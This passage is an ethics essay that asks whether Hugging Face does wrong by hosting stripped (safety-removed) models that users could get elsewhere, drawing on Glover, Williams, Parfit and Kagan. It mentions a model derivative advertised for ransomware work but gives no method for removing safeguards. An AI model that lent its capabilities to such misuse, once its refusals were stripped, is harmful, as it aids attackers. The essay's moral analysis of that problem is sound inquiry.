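Suppose that removing stripped models from Hugging Face really would change little, because people would get the same models from Ollama or a file-sharing archive. A defender of the company could then argue as follows:

1. The harm that people do with its stripped models would happen anyway.
2. An act that makes no difference to how much harm happens does no harm.
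3. So hosting the models does no harm, and there is nothing wrong with it.

Philosophers have discussed this kind of excuse for decades, often using weapons as the example. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Glover (1975) considered a scientist who thinks it would be better if nobody developed chemical weapons, but takes a job developing them because someone else otherwise would. Glover pointed out that if the excuse works for the scientist, it works for almost anything, since somebody will always be willing to be a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Few people would accept the excuse from them. Yet Glover found it very hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, because the result seems the same whoever takes the job.

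### Would the replacement do as much harm?

The excuse that others would supply the same model holds only if they would do at least as much harm. Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, imagined George, an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a rival who would probably pursue the research more zealously.

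George has a better excuse than most people, because the research would go more slowly with him in the job than with his zealous rival. A hub might offer a similar excuse, since outsiders can watch the supply of stripped models more easily there than in a members-only archive. But the hub is more like the rival than like George when it makes the models easy to find and run, because a less convenient host would probably supply fewer people.

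### Causing a harm that would have happened anyway

If the replacement would be just as convenient, however, this would be a case of pre-emption, in which one cause produces a result that a second cause would otherwise have produced.

A man tells two shopkeepers that he wants petrol to burn down his neighbour's house, and both are willing to sell it to him. He buys from the nearer shop and burns the house down. If the nearer shopkeeper had refused, the man would have bought petrol from the other one and burned the house down anyway. Even so, the nearer shopkeeper supplied the petrol that burned it. Similarly, if someone uses a model from Hugging Face to write threats, Hugging Face supplied the model, even if Ollama would have done so a minute later.

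So a supplier can help cause a harm that would have happened anyway. It is less clear whether what matters morally is helping to cause the harm or making a difference to whether it happens. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that, for moral purposes, an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This definition often leads to sensible choices. If a rescuer can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and someone else will certainly save the life, the rescuer should save the arm. But the definition also implies that the nearer shopkeeper does not harm the neighbour.

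Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does none by itself. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that excused them both, nobody would have acted wrongly, which is absurd. On Parfit's view, two hubs that host the same model can't each use the other's hosting as an excuse.

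A theory like this has to say who belongs to the group. The victim would also have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is not to blame. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the petrol case, the arsonist could have prevented the fire on their own, so the smallest group is just the arsonist, and neither shopkeeper is responsible. A hub could argue in the same way that all the responsibility lies with whoever misuses a model. But if there had been only one shop, its owner could also have prevented the fire by refusing to sell. It is hard to believe that a shopkeeper becomes innocent because a second shop opens next door, so the rule seems to suit people who attack a victim directly better than suppliers.

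Parfit later gave up the appeal to groups. His rough draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) distinguishes what would be right if people knew all the facts from what is right given their evidence. If neither gunman's shot makes a difference, neither acts wrongly given all the facts, although the two together do. But a gunman who doesn't know about the other has every reason to think his shot will kill someone, and deserves blame for firing it.

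This makes a hub's excuse depend on what the company had reason to believe when it decided to host the models. A company that never checked whether people could get them elsewhere can't defend that decision by pointing to a supplier it discovered later.

### When every host points to the others

Two hosts can also use this excuse at the same time. In the invented example of two similar hubs, removing the model would prevent about 0.3 harms if only one hub did it, but 2 if both did. If each hub keeps the model because removing it alone would achieve so little, those 2 harms still happen.

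The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell distinguishes two cases in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on his blog *Philosophy, et cetera*. In the first, everyone else is certain to cause a harm whatever one person does, so that person has no reason to make a futile gesture, and the fault lies with the others. In the second, which is more troubling, everyone follows the same moral rule correctly and the result is still bad. Two hubs that both follow the rule "host stripped models if another hub would" are in the second case. The rule lets both continue indefinitely, but if neither had started, it would not have given either an excuse to begin.

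A host might argue instead that its contribution is too small to count. Glover answered this argument by imagining 100 bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Parfit described a similar case, in which 1,000 torturers each press a button that increases the pain of 1,000 victims by an amount too small to notice, but together they cause agony.

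These examples apply well to small contributions that add up, but some copies of a model may add nothing. Every stolen bean leaves less food, whereas the tenth identical copy of a popular model may not help anyone who couldn't already get the model. Such a copy is more like the extra pint in another of Parfit's examples, in which people pour water into a cart for thirsty men in the desert. Once the cart is full, another pint only makes a pint spill over.

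Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, instead considered the chance of making a large difference. In his example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so 24 out of 25 purchases have no effect on the next order and one triggers an order for 25 more. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer. That averages one chicken per purchase, the same as if the butcher ordered one more chicken after every sale.

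Takedowns may have a similar threshold. Blocking one piracy site in Britain didn't move people to legal sites, but blocking dozens at once did. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten hosts offer stripped models. If six or more removed them, many people would give up looking, which would prevent two harms. Fewer removals would prevent none. One host's decision then matters only if exactly five of the other nine remove theirs. If the host thinks every number of other removals from zero to nine is equally likely, it has a 1 in 10 chance of making the difference, and its removal prevents 0.2 harms on average.

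But hosts usually know more than this. Kagan imagines a light on the butcher's counter that stays green while purchases have no effect, and accepts that a shopper who saw it could buy a chicken without making a difference. A host that knows the other nine will do nothing is in the same position as that shopper. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects the appeal to averages. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), another of Chappell's posts, the philosopher Julia Nefsky uses Budolfson's point that buffers in a supply chain can make people confident that they are far from any threshold. Copies of the model on other sites are a buffer of this kind.

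Nefsky had also replied to Kagan in 2011, questioning whether every collective harm has a triggering act. Chappell responded in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that if many acts together do harm, either many of them each make a very small difference or a few make a large one. The dispute continues, and *What Is the Point of Helping?* sides with Nefsky, calling Kagan's approach untenable. It also notes that some philosophers accept that nobody acts wrongly in such cases.

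Large hubs can coordinate more easily than millions of shoppers can, because there are few of them and they can talk to each other. Parfit argued that someone who could persuade a group to do better ought to do so, even if acting alone would achieve nothing. He also described conditional promises, in which each person agrees to act only if everyone else does. He thought large groups would rarely manage this. A handful of companies might, and a hub could offer to remove its stripped models if the other large hosts did the same. The offer would be easy to make, so a hub that made it and was refused would have a much better excuse for continuing to host the models than one that never tried.

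A hub might also act first and hope that others join in. In his 1988 draft, Parfit argued that where trying can't make things worse, even the slightest chance that enough others will join is a sufficient reason to try. But removal takes moderators' time, if nothing else. Suppose that the moderators at one of the two similar hubs could prevent 0.5 harms by doing other work. Removing the stripped models would prevent 0.3 harms if the other hub kept its own, and 1.7 if the other hub removed them too (the 2 harms prevented when both act, minus the 0.3 that the other hub would have prevented alone). On those figures, removal is the better use of their time if there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the other hub will act.

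### Does a large hub influence the others?

So far, we have treated other hosts' behaviour as fixed. But a large hub might affect what other hosts do, by making stripped models look acceptable or by setting a rule that others copy.

Glover thought that side effects like these were the most promising answer to the weapons scientist's excuse. A scientist who refuses the job on principle may slightly change what colleagues think of such work, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Similarly, a hub full of stripped models would look hypocritical if it asked other hosts to remove theirs. Glover admitted that an obscure scientist with a large family to feed might have so little influence that the excuse would still hold, whereas someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have a great deal. Hugging Face has 18 million users, so its influence is closer to Russell's than to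 the obscure scientist's.

Glover also described spirals, in which one person's choice makes others more likely to choose the same way. Votes for a small party make it look more electable, which attracts more voters, and selling a currency makes it look less safe, which leads more people to sell. Hosting stripped models could create a similar spiral, because uploaders want an audience and users go where the models are. If the largest hub stopped hosting them, some uploaders might lose interest, or all of them might move to another site and start again.

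There is some evidence that Hugging Face's decisions affect other suppliers. For example, under the members-only archive's current rules, it could not add new stripped models if Hugging Face stopped hosting them. But the archive uses Hugging Face only as a reference, which doesn't show that the archive's organisers take moral guidance from Hugging Face.

Other evidence points to a weaker influence. The October takedown did not deter even the uploader concerned, who Stokel-Walker found had updated another unrestricted model only days before the article appeared. But this is a poor test of whether other hosts would copy a clear rule, because Hugging Face did not give them one.

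Williams warned that claims about remote effects are usually very uncertain, and that people accept implausible ones because they lead to the respectable answer. One such claim, that hosting makes stripped models look acceptable, is plausible because these models appear beside models from famous companies, on pages with the same layout. Researchers could test it by showing people the same stripped model on Hugging Face and on an unfamiliar site, and asking how acceptable it seems to use the model. They could also check whether other hosts change their rules after a large hub changes its own.

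If one of the two similar hubs removed the model and this created a 10% chance that the other would follow, the removal would prevent 0.47 harms on average instead of 0.3. Influence would also weaken the excuse that others would supply the model anyway, because a hub whose example had encouraged others to host stripped models would have helped to create those alternatives. Parfit says something similar about two gunmen who agree in advance to shoot. Each can say that the other's bullet would have killed the victim, but each made the other more likely to fire.

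### What a host can fairly say in its defence

If removing a model would change nothing, its host may do more good with other work. Parfit imagines 100 trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. If four people are already willing, a fifth should go and save ten people somewhere else. Moderators also have limited time. Stokel-Walker's article links to a June 2026 report that Hugging Face hosted "nudification" tools aimed at senior American politicians. Removing those may well do more good than removing the latest copy of a stripped text model. But this argument defends a hub only if its moderators do that other work.

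A host can also argue that the person who misuses a model is responsible for the misuse. Williams's idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does", and not in the same way for what others do, gives this some support. But the same idea makes a hub specially responsible for what it chooses to publish. Others can also be at fault when the user is fully responsible. A shopkeeper who sells petrol to someone he knows is planning arson is at fault, even though the arsonist is fully responsible for the fire.

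A supplier's responsibility depends heavily on what it knows. A shopkeeper who sells petrol to a seemingly ordinary motorist does nothing wrong, even if the motorist turns out to be an arsonist. Hugging Face is usually in the same position, because it can't tell which of the many people downloading a stripped model are dangerous. Its position is worse when a model's page advertises what the model can do for an attacker, as with the GLM-5.3 derivative whose creators mention ransomware.

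Some people would want a hub to remove stripped models even if that prevented nothing, so that the hub had no part in the harm. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admired people who live by it but thought they could be too concerned with their own purity, especially when other people suffer for it. Removing stripped models could hurt a hub's honest users in this way. But where removal is futile because the models are easy to replace, honest users can replace them too, so they lose little.

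Whether hubs should allow stripped models at all is the question on which Arditi told Stokel-Walker of feeling torn.
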